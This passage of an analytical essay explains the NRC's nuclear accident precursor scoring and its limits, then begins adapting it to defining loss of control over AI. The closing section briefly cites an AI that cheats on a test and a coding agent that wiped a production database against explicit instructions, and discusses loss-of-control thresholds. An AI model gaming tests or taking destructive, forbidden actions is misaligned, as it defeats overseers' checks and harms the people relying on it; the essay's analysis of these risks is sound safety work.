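The frequency of this sequence is now 50 times higher. The analyst does the same calculation even if generator B was called on and ran perfectly, because the model counts observed failures as failures but gives anything that worked its usual chance of failing. Otherwise, every event that stopped short of core damage would score zero. The program gave the 1977 Davis-Besse event a score of about one in 1,000, although the crew shut the block valve in time and the core was unharmed.

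Analysts count only some faults as failures. Under the NRC handbook they use, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), they normally model a part as failed if it needs repair or replacement before it can work again. If a part is less reliable than usual, they can raise its failure probability instead. A part that shows early signs of trouble but still does its job does not count as a failure. For example, a diesel generator might take 20 seconds to pick up its electrical load when the plant's rules require 10. The plant might have to report the delay, but analysts would model the generator as having worked if its power arrived in time to deal with the initiating event.

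### Conditional core damage probability

When an initiating event has happened, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

CCDP = P(core damage | the initiating event and the observed failures)

The vertical bar means "given". The calculation leaves out how often such events occur, because this one did occur. If the example plant loses offsite power while generator A is not working, its CCDP is 0.02 × 0.035, or 7×10⁻⁴, about one in 1,400. With both generators in normal condition, the CCDP would be 1.4×10⁻⁵.

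### Increase in core damage probability

When equipment was impaired but nothing called on it, the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the time the condition lasted:

ΔCDP ≈ (core damage frequency with the condition − normal core damage frequency) × exposure time

Suppose the example plant's core damage frequency from all causes is normally 1×10⁻⁵ a year. The dead generator adds about 2×10⁻⁵, which brings it to 3×10⁻⁵. If the generator was dead for 92 days, then:

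ΔCDP ≈ (3×10⁻⁵ − 1×10⁻⁵) per year × 92/365 years ≈ 5×10⁻⁶

This is about one in 200,000. The formula approximates the exact probability of core damage over a period T, which is 1 − e^(−frequency × T). The two are practically equal at frequencies this low.

The same generator failure scores 7×10⁻⁴ if a storm brings down the power lines and 5×10⁻⁶ if it doesn't. This 140-fold difference is entirely due to luck. Because the failure gets a score even when the lines stay up, the NRC can learn about the generator before a storm brings them down. If a reactor trips while equipment is impaired, analysts calculate both measures and use the higher one.

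### Exposure time

The exposure time can matter as much as what failed. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee shut the wrong valve in one train of a cooling system while the other train was out for maintenance, so the plant lost the safety function entirely. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the NRC rated the error as having very low safety significance.

When a failure is found in a test, it is harder to tell when it began. The reporting rules usually date it to the test itself, but the NRC's analysts are stricter. If the damage happened when the equipment last ran, or if investigators can't determine the cause, the analysts count all the time since the last successful run. If the part deteriorated gradually while idle, as with corrosion, and nobody can tell when it became unusable, they count half of that time. In both cases they normally add the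 repair time. A plant might therefore not have to report an unexplained failure as a prohibited condition, even though an analyst would score the failure back to the previous test.

Some equipment wears out only while running. The NRC handbook gives the example of a component that runs for four hours in each monthly test and fails on 30 September after 36 hours in total. In the model, it must run for 24 hours in an emergency. It ran its last 24 hours over the last six tests, so analysts treat it as unavailable for the previous six months, even though it had been passing its tests.

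Analysts usually count no more than one year of the time a condition existed. A design flaw present since construction therefore gets the same score as an identical flaw that appeared 12 months ago, and the analyst mentions the longer period in the written analysis.

### Thresholds

An event counts as a precursor if its score is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, though the threshold can be higher for initiating events. The labels for more serious precursors start at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* also gives the equivalent colors in the Significance Determination Process, which the agency uses to rate inspection findings.

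| Score (CCDP or ΔCDP) | Precursor program | Inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Not a precursor | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Precursor | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Precursor | Yellow |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Important precursor | Red |
| 10⁻³ or above | Significant precursor | Red |

The storm would thus raise the example plant's failed generator from an ordinary precursor to an important one. The NRC includes significant precursors in its annual reports to Congress.

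The threshold for an initiating event depends on the plant. Analysts take the plant's CCDP for a trip in which it permanently loses both main feedwater and the condenser, the usual outlet for the reactor's heat, while all safety equipment remains sound. If that figure is above 10⁻⁶, it becomes the threshold. The NRC has used this rule since 1988 to keep routine trips out of the precursor count.

The rule can also exclude events more serious than routine trips. At Waterford in Louisiana, a main transformer failed on 21 March 2024, started a fire and tripped the reactor. Half of the plant's safety equipment lost offsite power and had to run on a diesel generator. The feedwater valves did not adjust automatically and let in so much water that the reactor cooled too far, which set off an emergency injection signal. The fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the fire. The event's CCDP was 6×10⁻⁶,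 below Waterford's threshold of 1.8×10⁻⁵, so the event did not count as a precursor.

Four months later, a switchyard fire at South Texas shut down Unit 1, which lost all offsite power for more than 15 minutes. All three emergency generators and all four auxiliary feedwater pumps started. The CCDP was 4×10⁻⁶, lower than Waterford's, but the event qualified as a precursor because the threshold at South Texas was also lower.

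Comparing an event with a bad but uncomplicated trip at the same plant shows whether the event was unusual for that plant. But a plant that copes poorly with losing feedwater and its condenser has a higher threshold, so a count of precursors can leave out an event that came closer to core damage than one it includes. The scores are therefore better than the count for comparing plants.

### Common-cause failure

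The calculation for the example plant assumed that its generators fail independently. The beta-factor model drops this assumption by splitting the failure probability of one component, Q, into two parts. A fraction β of failures comes from causes that disable both components, and the rest are independent:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 0.02 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.002 + 0.0003, or about 0.0023. If the generators failed independently, the probability of losing both would be 0.0004, so a shared cause in one failure out of ten makes losing both almost six times as likely. Most of the 0.0023 comes from the first term, so making each generator more reliable lowers the total only roughly in proportion to Q, rather than to Q².

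Ayoub and colleagues use values of β from 2 to 20 percent. They call the model conservative. For systems with more than two trains, the model assumes that a shared cause disables all of them, while more elaborate models in the NRC's handbook can also represent causes that disable only some.

Common-cause failure also affects the score when one component has failed. If generator A broke down for an unknown reason, the same cause may also affect B, so the probability that B fails too rises from 0.02 to 0.0023 / 0.02, or about 0.12. In the storm, this raises the plant's CCDP from 7×10⁻⁴ to about 4×10⁻³, which changes the event from an important precursor to a significant one. But if A was out for planned maintenance, its absence doesn't suggest a problem with B, and B's failure probability stays at 0.02. The cause the plant reports in its LER can therefore change the score by a factor of six.

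β covers only what the rest of the model leaves out. In its guidance on the subject, the NRC defines common-cause failures as dependent failures whose causes do not appear explicitly in the model. A valve that feeds two pumps can have its own basic event, while the chance that a crew lubricated both pumps wrongly usually ends up in β.

A poor safety culture or a bad set of procedures can weaken several systems at once, and Ayoub and colleagues point out that risk models typically leave this out. They set the corresponding β between 0.02 and 2 percent, partly from their own database of nuclear events. For a system that fails once in 10,000 demands, this implies a probability between 2×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶ that one shared cause makes several systems fail. The estimate is rough, with a range spanning a factor of 100, but leaving this term out of a model sets the probability to zero.

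### Overlapping failures

The program also looks for what the NRC calls windowed events, in which two or more pieces of equipment were unavailable at the same time, whatever the reasons. Investigators may discover an overlap only later. For example, if a backup cooling pump fails a test 20 days after a reactor trip, and investigators find that it would not have worked during the trip either, the analyst treats the pump as failed when scoring the trip.

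To find overlaps, analysts search the plant's other LERs, going back at most a year. This search misses some overlaps because plants usually don't have to file an LER when one train fails and another is available. Analysts find some of the missing ones through inspection reports and conversations with the agency's regional analysts.

Planned maintenance needs special care because the SPAR models already include it. In the NRC's example, a diesel generator is out for testing or maintenance 1.48 percent of the time, or about 32 hours over three months. If one generator was broken for three months and the other was in maintenance for 15 hours of that time, the standard model already covers the overlap. If the overlap was much longer than average, the analyst splits the exposure time into the period with both generators out and the period with only the broken one out, calculates each separately,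 and adds the results.

The NRC analysis of South Texas Unit 1 shows how much the overlaps can matter. On 5 October 2024, a relief valve on the pressurizer failed to open from the control room during a test. A loose connection had prevented manual opening since November 2021. The danger at Three Mile Island was a relief valve that stayed open, but a crew may also need to open one. If all feedwater fails, they can pump cold water into the reactor and let hot water and steam out through the relief valves, a method called feed and bleed. During the one year of the fault that the analyst could count, the plant's second relief valve was also out for testing or maintenance for about 36 hours.

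Those 36 hours made up 0.4 percent of the year but accounted for about 13 percent of the valve's score. During them, risk accumulated about 38 times as fast as when the second valve was available.

Even so, the SPAR model gave a ΔCDP of only 5.6×10⁻⁷, well below the threshold. But the model did not include fires inside the plant, so the analyst estimated their effect from the plant's own risk assessment. In that assessment, fires cause core damage at a frequency of 6.3×10⁻⁷ a year, and losing the valve multiplies this by 1.78:

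(1.78 − 1) × 6.3×10⁻⁷ per year × 1 year ≈ 4.9×10⁻⁷

This brought the total to about 1.1×10⁻⁶, just over the threshold for a precursor. Four other faults had overlapped with the valve's during the year, three in cooling water systems and one in an emergency injection pump. None was a precursor by itself, but together they added 1.4×10⁻⁶, raising the total to about 2.5×10⁻⁶. The NRC reported it as 3×10⁻⁶.

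That total is hard to interpret. Without the broken valve, the four other faults would still have scored about 1.3×10⁻⁶, so only a small part of what they added came from their overlap with the valve failure. The total is closer to the risk the plant accumulated over the year than to the risk from the valve. This is useful to know about South Texas, and the program is partly meant to add up faults that are minor on their own. But a table entry reading "relief valve, 3×10⁻⁶" would mislead readers about the risk from relief valves.

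The July loss of offsite power also fell within the year, but the analyst left its score out of the total to avoid counting it twice. The two events did interact, since the plant's CCDP on the day of the power loss was 3.6×10⁻⁶ and would have been 3.0×10⁻⁶ with a working valve.

### Recovery by operators

An analyst first calculates a score assuming the crew does not get failed equipment working again. The analyst then considers whether the crew could have restored the lost function in another way or repaired the equipment in time.

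A plant's owner needs evidence to convince the NRC that operators could have made up for failed equipment. Suppose a reactor trips with one auxiliary feedwater train unavailable, and the owner argues that a standby feedwater system could have taken over. To get credit, the owner has to document the system and show that written procedures for using it existed before the event, that the operators had trained on them, and that there would have been enough time. Equipment installed afterwards does not count. The analyst also has to consider whether using the alternative would have made anything worse, for example by occupying people who could otherwise have been fixing the failed train.

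Recovery credit can matter for an event near the threshold. In a September 2024 test at Grand Gulf in Mississippi, the breaker for an emergency cooling pump opened immediately after the generator started. An NRC analyst assumed the breaker would have done the same in any loss of offsite power over the previous year, but gave credit for the operators' ability to restart the pump. The result was 8×10⁻⁷, just under one in a million.

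### Uncertainty

The probabilities in a SPAR model are estimates, so the software repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values for each one and produces a range of scores. The results below are for the period when the South Texas plant had one working relief valve.

| Point in the range | ΔCDP |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 3.6×10⁻⁸ |
| Median | 2.1×10⁻⁷ |
| Mean | 4.4×10⁻⁷ |
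| 95th percentile | 1.5×10⁻⁶ |

The top of the range is about 40 times the bottom, and the precursor threshold lies inside it. The mean is twice the median because a few high values pull it up. Analysts generally compare the mean with the threshold, so those high values affect the outcome.

But this range covers only the numbers in the model. It leaves out the effect of anything missing from the model, and at South Texas the missing fires nearly doubled the score. It also leaves out the analyst's assumptions about how the plant works. After reviewing cooling calculations for the plant, the analyst changed the model so that one open relief valve would be enough for feed and bleed. If the plant needed both valves, the broken one would have ruled out feed and bleed for the entire year instead of 36 hours.

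For choices like these, the NRC asks analysts to do a sensitivity analysis where possible, changing one assumption and rerunning the model. If the event stays on the same side of the threshold, the assumption has little effect on the classification. A score near the threshold may depend on an assumption that two competent analysts would make differently.

### The Significance Determination Process

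The NRC has another program that produces very similar numbers. The Significance Determination Process rates the mistakes that its inspectors find at plants, which the agency calls performance deficiencies. For the more complicated cases, analysts use the same SPAR models and the same handbook. (A third kind of assessment, which the agency aims to finish within several days of an event, helps it decide how large an inspection to send.)

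The Significance Determination Process rates one mistake at a time. If a maintenance error disables one diesel generator while the other is out for unrelated reasons, inspectors generally do not hold the overlap against the plant. The error did not cause the overlap, and the rating is supposed to be fair to the plant's owner. The precursor program does count the overlap, because its score should describe the plant's actual condition, and the plant had no emergency generator.

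To save work, the precursor program adopts the inspection rating, but only if the reactor didn't trip, the inspectors identified a mistake, and the rating didn't leave out any overlapping failures. The event's official result is then a color instead of a number, which loses some detail because one White finding can be nearly ten times as serious as another.

Inspections can also add events that the reporting rules don't cover. In October 2024, a diesel generator at Waterford failed during a 24-hour test. The plant filed no LER, but inspectors preliminarily rated the problem above Green, and Hunter's report counts it as a precursor with an exposure time of 94 days.

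At other times only the precursor program produces a result. After a diesel generator failed at the two-reactor Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the NRC preliminarily rated the problem above Green, then reviewed the owner's evaluation and decided there had been no performance deficiency. It found a minor violation in the plant's maintenance instructions but could not directly attribute the failure to it. The Significance Determination Process therefore had nothing to rate. Because the generator had still failed, the precursor program ran its own analysis and calculated a ΔCDP of 1×10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5×10⁻⁶ for the other.

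## What the scores have shown and how far they can be trusted

The NRC publishes the program's results once a year. The latest edition, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), came out on 16 June 2026. According to a notice in that day's Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met the criteria for an abnormal occurrence, the kind of event the NRC must report to Congress. Those criteria include significant precursors, so the year had none. The previous edition covers 2024 and also reviews a decade of results.

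### The record from 2015 to 2024

Hunter counts ten precursors in 2024. Of the 24 LERs that passed that year's first screening, eight described precursors. One of the eight, about a failed diesel generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, counts twice because the failure affected both reactors there. The tenth precursor was the generator failure at Waterford, for which the plant filed no LER.

The decade from 2015 to 2024 had 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total since the program began. But two of them, both losses of offsite power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk. The number of precursors in a year is therefore a poor measure of that year's risk, which depends mostly on whether a rare, severe event happened.

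Six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved emergency diesel generators. Hunter counts 16 such precursors in the last three years, which ties the program's record, set in 1990–1992 when the country had more reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) lists Hope Creek in New Jersey among five reactors under extra NRC oversight, because the plant had not properly identified and corrected a water leak into a diesel generator's lubricating oil.

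Hunter's report tests nine groups of precursors for trends. It gives each a p-value, the probability that chance would produce a trend at least that strong if the true rate were constant, and counts a trend as real if the p-value is 0.05 or below. Diesel generator failures have a p-value of 0.2, so the report counts no trend for them. Only precursors at boiling water reactors meet the threshold, with a decline whose p-value is exactly 0.05. If every true rate were constant, nine independent tests would still produce at least one false trend 37 percent of the time, so this decline may be due to chance.

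The report concludes from the lack of any rising trend that the owners' risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective, but the tests can't support so strong a conclusion. Two important precursors in ten years are statistically compatible with a true average of about 0.2 to 7 per decade, so the rate of the events that account for most of the risk could double without anyone being able to tell.

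The count also depends on how hard inspectors look. About half of the decade's precursors came from their findings, down from 69 percent in the ten years to 2016. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, the NRC reviewed precursor events among other data before it revised its baseline inspections. In 2025 it had already cut inspection hours by steering inspectors toward the minimum number of samples. Most events that inspectors rate would reach the precursor program through LERs anyway, but the one at Waterford would not have. If inspectors find fewer such failures, the count will fall even if the plants are no safer, and the NRC could take the lower count as grounds for inspecting less.

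### The most serious precursors

The NRC also keeps a list of significant precursors, the events that scored one in 1,000 or higher. Three Mile Island is not on it because that accident did damage the core. The table gives six of the entries.

| Date | Plant | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1, Alabama | A cable fire disabled the emergency cooling systems | 4×10⁻¹ |
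| March 1978 | Rancho Seco, California | An instrument failure stopped the feedwater and misled the operators | 3×10⁻¹ |
| December 1977 | Davis-Besse, Ohio | Both emergency feedwater pumps proved unusable in a test | 3×10⁻² |
| June 1985 | Davis-Besse | The plant lost all feedwater and a relief valve failed to close | 10⁻² |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Acid had corroded the top of the reactor vessel | 6×10⁻³ |
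| September 1977 | Davis-Besse | A relief valve stuck open | 10⁻³ |

At Browns Ferry, an engineer using a candle to check a wall seal for air leaks started a fire that damaged the control cables of two reactors. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems and the instruments that monitored the core's power. The crew kept the core cool with pumps meant for other jobs, including the control rod drive pumps. The analysts' score implies a 40 percent chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

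At Rancho Seco, a failed power supply disabled many of the control room's instruments and cut off the main feedwater, and the reactor tripped. The remaining readings had drifted and falsely showed enough water in the steam generators, so the operators were slow to open the emergency feedwater valves, and a steam generator boiled dry. The crew acted reasonably on a false reading, as the crew at Three Mile Island did a year later.

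The list has 21 events from 1977 to 1979, 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one since. The plants almost certainly became safer, given how much the industry changed its training, procedures and equipment after Three Mile Island. But the first analyses used much simpler models than the NRC has now, so the scores of 1978 and 2002 are not quite comparable.

Davis-Besse appears seven times.

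### The corrosion at Davis-Besse, 2002

A reactor vessel has a removable steel lid called the vessel head. In a pressurized water reactor, the control rod drives pass through it in metal tubes called nozzles. The cooling water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps operators control the chain reaction. At Davis-Besse, some nozzles cracked and water leaked onto the head, where the acid corroded the steel for years.

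Workers repairing the nozzles found the cavity on 5 March 2002, according to an NRC press release (2002). The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International described a hole measuring 4 by 5 inches and 6 inches deep, which went through the structural steel to the stainless steel liner inside. The liner is meant to protect the vessel from corrosion, but at that spot it alone had been holding back water at about 150 atmospheres.

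Nine years earlier, in 1993, the industry and the NRC had discussed whether undetected nozzle leaks could badly corrode a vessel head, according to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. The industry concluded that this was unlikely because somebody would find the leaks first, and the NRC agreed. That conclusion depended on people at each plant looking for leaks and recognizing them.

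Staff at Davis-Besse saw signs of the corrosion but didn't recognize them. An NRC inspection team found that evidence of it had been present since at least 1998. In a letter to the plant, the NRC wrote that the plant's program for controlling boric acid called for cleaning and inspection, but that the plant had not carried it out effectively. Maintenance crews also missed signs elsewhere in the containment. For example, rust and boric acid had been clogging the radiation monitors' filters, and the crews kept replacing the filters.

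The raw notes of the NRC's task force on the case, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), are more specific, though they are not findings. They record that several people helped clean the head without raising the issue, and that a problem report from 1996 stayed open so long that it became one of the ten oldest at the plant. According to the notes, a former vice president had not thought boric acid on the head was important, and the boric acid program did not cover the head until May 2002, two months after the discovery.

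The regulator had much of the same information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on its investigation of the case in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). During the plant's refueling in 2000, a resident inspector was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the head. GAO found that the NRC's inspectors knew of signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognize their importance or fully pass on what they knew.

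The NRC had one more chance to have Davis-Besse inspected in late 2001. After the Oconee plant found cracks in its nozzles that year, the agency asked plants with similar reactors about theirs. Its staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, replied that it could safely run until its refueling at the end of March 2002, according to NIRS, an antinuclear group. The NRC shelved the order and let the reactor run until 16 February 2002.

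None of this obviously violated the reporting rules, because a plant has to report a degraded barrier only after somebody discovers that it is degraded. The cavity lay under a crust of boric acid, and the plant's staff believed the acid came from leaking flanges higher up, which was a familiar problem. The technical specifications allow no leakage through the wall of the coolant boundary, but this limit too has an effect only once somebody determines that there is such a leak.

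The vessel head also had no pass-or-fail test like those for pumps and generators. Nobody had specified, for example, how much of its surface inspectors had to see bare, or how much boric acid required an explanation before the reactor could restart. The reporting duty therefore depended on the same judgment that had already gone wrong.

The NRC's task force concluded that the event was preventable. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC summary, lists three reasons for it:

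- The NRC, the owner and the industry did not adequately review and follow up relevant experience from other plants.
- The owner did not make sure that safety problems at the plant got proper attention.
- The NRC did not bring the information it had into its assessments of the plant's safety.

The task force made 51 recommendations, and a senior review team endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency was less receptive to outside criticism. The NRC (2004) objected in a letter to GAO that the draft audit did not give "a balanced perspective" on its actions.

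### What the Davis-Besse score means

The precursor program gave the event a score of 6×10⁻³, or about one in 170. The score covers the cracked nozzles and the corroded head, along with two faults in the emergency water supply. If the liner had burst, pumps would have had to replace the lost water, first from a tank and then by recirculating what had collected in a sump at the bottom of the containment. The analysts found that debris could have clogged the screen over the sump and that the high-pressure pumps might not have lasted while recirculating.

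Within weeks of the discovery, people had disagreed about whether the emergency systems would have worked. In an interview with Ideastream Public Media (2002), an Ohio broadcaster, Jan Strassma of the NRC said that the systems could have kept the reactor cool, although a burst would have seriously challenged them. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, replied that, according to the NRC's own research, those systems would not work at 82 percent of US plants. He also accused the owner of not reporting earlier signs of corrosion. The later score partly supported his view, since it counted the sump as a potential failure at this plant.

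GAO called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island. However, four events between May 1979 and June 1985 have higher precursor scores, and a fault in the emergency pumping system at Shearon Harris in North Carolina, found in 1991, has the same score. Both judgments can be reasonable. GAO was concerned with how many people had missed the problem and for how long, which also matters for the next problem. Precursor scores don't reflect this, because analysts count at most one year of a condition and assess the equipment instead of the organization.

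The Davis-Besse score is also less certain than most. Plants test pumps and diesel generators thousands of times, so analysts know fairly well how often this equipment fails. But no plant had run with a hole like this one, so analysts had to use engineering calculations and judgment to estimate the chance that the liner would burst.

### Why the 1977 event ranks so low

The 1977 event at Davis-Besse, in which a relief valve stuck, closely resembled the later accident at Three Mile Island, yet its score of 10⁻³ was barely high enough to put it on the list. The failure of both feedwater pumps at the same plant, less than three months later, scored 30 times higher, and the event at Rancho Seco scored 300 times higher. The analysts scored the stuck valve after Three Mile Island, so ignorance of that accident can't explain the low score. A regulator who had these scores in January 1979 and worked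 down from the highest would have reached the stuck valve near the end.

Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island, which makes ten with the accident. If each event had one chance in 1,000 of ending in core damage, the chance of at least one such ending in ten would be about 1 percent. So either the industry was very unlucky or 10⁻³ was too low for an event of this type. (The comparison is rough, because the ten events differed, and nobody would be counting relief valves if the accident had not involved one. Davis-Besse also had less decay heat to remove than a reactor at full power.)

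The most likely weak point is the probability of human error. Suppose an analyst assigns a 3 percent chance that the crew fails to close the block valve in time, and a 3 percent chance that the emergency pumps then fail to replace the water. The product is 9×10⁻⁴, close to the published score. But both crews cut back their pumps, as they had been trained to do. If the analyst treats that cutback as almost certain, the score rises to about 3×10⁻², the same as for the two failed feedwater pumps. Such a fact can raise the score only if somebody first notices that it changes an assumption in the model.

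Scores are therefore a poor way to decide which reports people should read, and work better as a check on reports somebody has already understood.

An event at Crystal River in Florida shows how much that understanding helped. In February 1980, eleven months after Three Mile Island, a power failure opened a relief valve, which stayed open. About 70 percent of the instruments affected by the failure became useless or inaccurate. This time the operators decided they knew too little to justify turning off the high-pressure pumps. The pumps filled the system, and about 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the containment, but the core stayed covered. The event scored 5×10⁻³, five times the score of the 1977 Davis-Besse event, although the Crystal River crew handled theirs better.

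### Estimating accident frequency from precursors

If each score is the probability that an event would end in core damage, the sum of the scores should be close to the number of accidents. For the significant precursors from 1974 to 1979, the sum is about 0.95, and there was one accident. Since 1980 the sum is about 0.06, and there have been no accidents. This match is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for almost three quarters of the first sum and there was only one accident to compare it with. If the true expected number were either 0.2 or 3, the chance of exactly one accident would still be about 15 percent.

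Dividing such a sum by the total years that reactors have operated gives an estimate of how often a reactor suffers core damage. Minarick and Kukielka did this in their 1982 report and arrived at 1.7 to 4.5 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years, so their estimate was 34 to 90 times as high. Critics of nuclear power took the precursor record as evidence that the estimates from risk models had been far too low. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations reviewed the report and argued for a much lower figure.

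The industry had a point, because adding up the scores counts some of the risk more than once. When the previous section's example plant loses offsite power, an analyst gives a diesel generator that failed a failure probability of 1, and gives one that worked its usual 0.02. Averaged over many such events, each generator contributes

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396

which is almost double the true value of 0.02. With two generators the error is squared:

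(0.0396 / 0.02)² ≈ 3.9

An analyst who scored every loss of offsite power at this plant and added the scores would overestimate the frequency of core damage from this sequence by a factor of almost four. With three generators, the factor would be nearly eight. The error comes from adding the scores, each of which is still a fair estimate of how likely core damage was, given the failures that occurred.

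Adding up the scores for degraded conditions has a similar problem, because a plant's normal core damage frequency already includes the usual chance that a generator is broken. When one breaks, the analyst adds ΔCDP to the plant's total but subtracts nothing for the months when both generators work. The total therefore grows even if the equipment fails exactly as often as the model predicts.

A better method uses the events as data about how reliable the parts are. Analysts count how often generators failed and how often they worked, update the estimated failure probability of 0.02, and run the model again, so that each event counts once. Vicki Bier reviewed such methods in *Statistical Methods for the Use of Accident Precursor Data in Estimating the Frequency of Rare Events* (1993). These methods avoid the double counting but lose the main appeal of adding scores, which is that it seems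 to measure risk directly from experience.

The NRC now mostly avoids the problem, because estimating the national frequency of core damage is not among the program's stated objectives. Those objectives include checking whether the agency's other programs work and improving the SPAR models. The NRC still adds scores to produce a yearly index of the average plant's risk from precursors. If the double counting stays about the same from year to year, the index can show a trend even though its level is too high. Over the last decade, it shows no statistically significant trend (p = 0.7).

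### What the models leave out

Other errors make the total too low. Most SPAR models still don't include fires or floods inside the plant, although a fire has the highest score on the list. The program does score a fire that trips a reactor. When a pump breaks, however, the analyst has to use the owner's studies, some of which date from the mid-1990s, to judge how much the failure would have mattered in a fire. Analyses of degraded conditions have included earthquakes only since 2018 and high winds only since 2020. A fault can therefore score higher today than the same fault did in 2015, which complicates comparisons across the decade.

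The program can also miss overlapping failures. An analyst may finish analyzing one fault before the plant sends in an LER about a second fault from the same period, and the program does not redo finished analyses. An analyst then looks for the overlap only if the second report passes screening.

A more basic limit is that a model contains only the sequences somebody has thought of. Hunter reports that the past decade revealed no new ways for components to fail and no change in the likelihood of accident sequences. That is reassuring about familiar failures but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, because reviewers screen events against a list of known problems. The screening criteria also let reviewers keep any event that seems dangerous from experience, which is probably the best protection against missing an unfamiliar failure. The people who considered corroded vessel heads in 1993,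 however, had thought of the right sequence but were wrong about its probability.

Hindsight introduces another bias. After an accident, people easily find the earlier event that resembled it but forget the hundreds of others that seemed just as important and were not followed by an accident. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a National Academy of Engineering volume edited by Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, treats this as a problem of where to set the threshold. Setting it too high misses real warnings, while setting it too low buries them in false alarms. The NRC requires many reports and discards most of them at the first screening, which is manageable with fewer than 200 reports a year.

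The NRC also has a stake in the results because one of its performance goals before Congress is to prevent precursors of high safety significance. A high score at a plant therefore reflects on the regulator as well as the owner. When the commissioners moved the program to the research office in 1998, they insisted that such assessments stay independent of licensing. A second analyst and a manager check every evaluation, and the plant's owner gets 30 days to comment on a precursor before the NRC completes the analysis. Outside critics have no equivalent chance to comment in the formal review, and they can read the detailed analyses only once they are public.

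### Near misses as reassurance

Even an accurate score may not persuade people, because they tend to treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier drives in such weather had ended safely took more risk, although the stated chance of damage was the same.

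A run of safe outcomes is some evidence that a risk is small, but this reasoning goes wrong when people already have good information about the risk, or when the safe outcomes are few and depended heavily on chance. *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) describes a broader tendency to confuse luck with skill, and compares judging performance by its raw outcome with judging it by an outcome adjusted for risk. Davis-Besse had an excellent record by raw outcome in February 2002, because its core had never been damaged and its vessel head had held through years of boric acid deposits.

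Precursor scoring is a fairly direct remedy, because it credits equipment that happened to work with only its usual reliability. But the scores can also reassure an organization, since a result of one in 100,000 sounds safe, and so does a decade with the fewest precursors on record.

How people describe a near miss also seems to affect how cautious they are afterward. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions after a near miss that looked like a disaster avoided, and more after one that looked like a disaster that almost happened. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse fits either description, but the NRC's early notice, which left out the misread leak, made it look like a disaster avoided.

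## End states and safety barriers for AI loss of control

Reactor analysts can score an event because they agree on an end state, core damage. A precursor program for AI would need a definition of loss of control that works the same way. People must be able to tell whether loss of control has happened, and it should be a step on the path to a catastrophe. Most existing definitions serve other purposes.

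### Choosing an end state

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left unclear whether an extremely costly recovery counted. The new wording includes such cases, but it describes something close to the catastrophe itself. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it excludes everything short of catastrophic risk. In reactor terms, this is closer to a large release than to core damage. It is also hard to observe, since nobody can know that control is impossible to regain until many attempts have failed.

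The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU AI Act, has a much broader definition of loss of control. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Engineers can test each of these abilities, and people could lose them long before a catastrophe. But "reliably direct" is so broad that a system that cheats on a test might already qualify, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, point out. So might a coding agent that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. If events this common counted as the end state, few lesser events would be left to count as precursors.

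Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They draw the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. That is the threshold, adjusted for inflation, at which a 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

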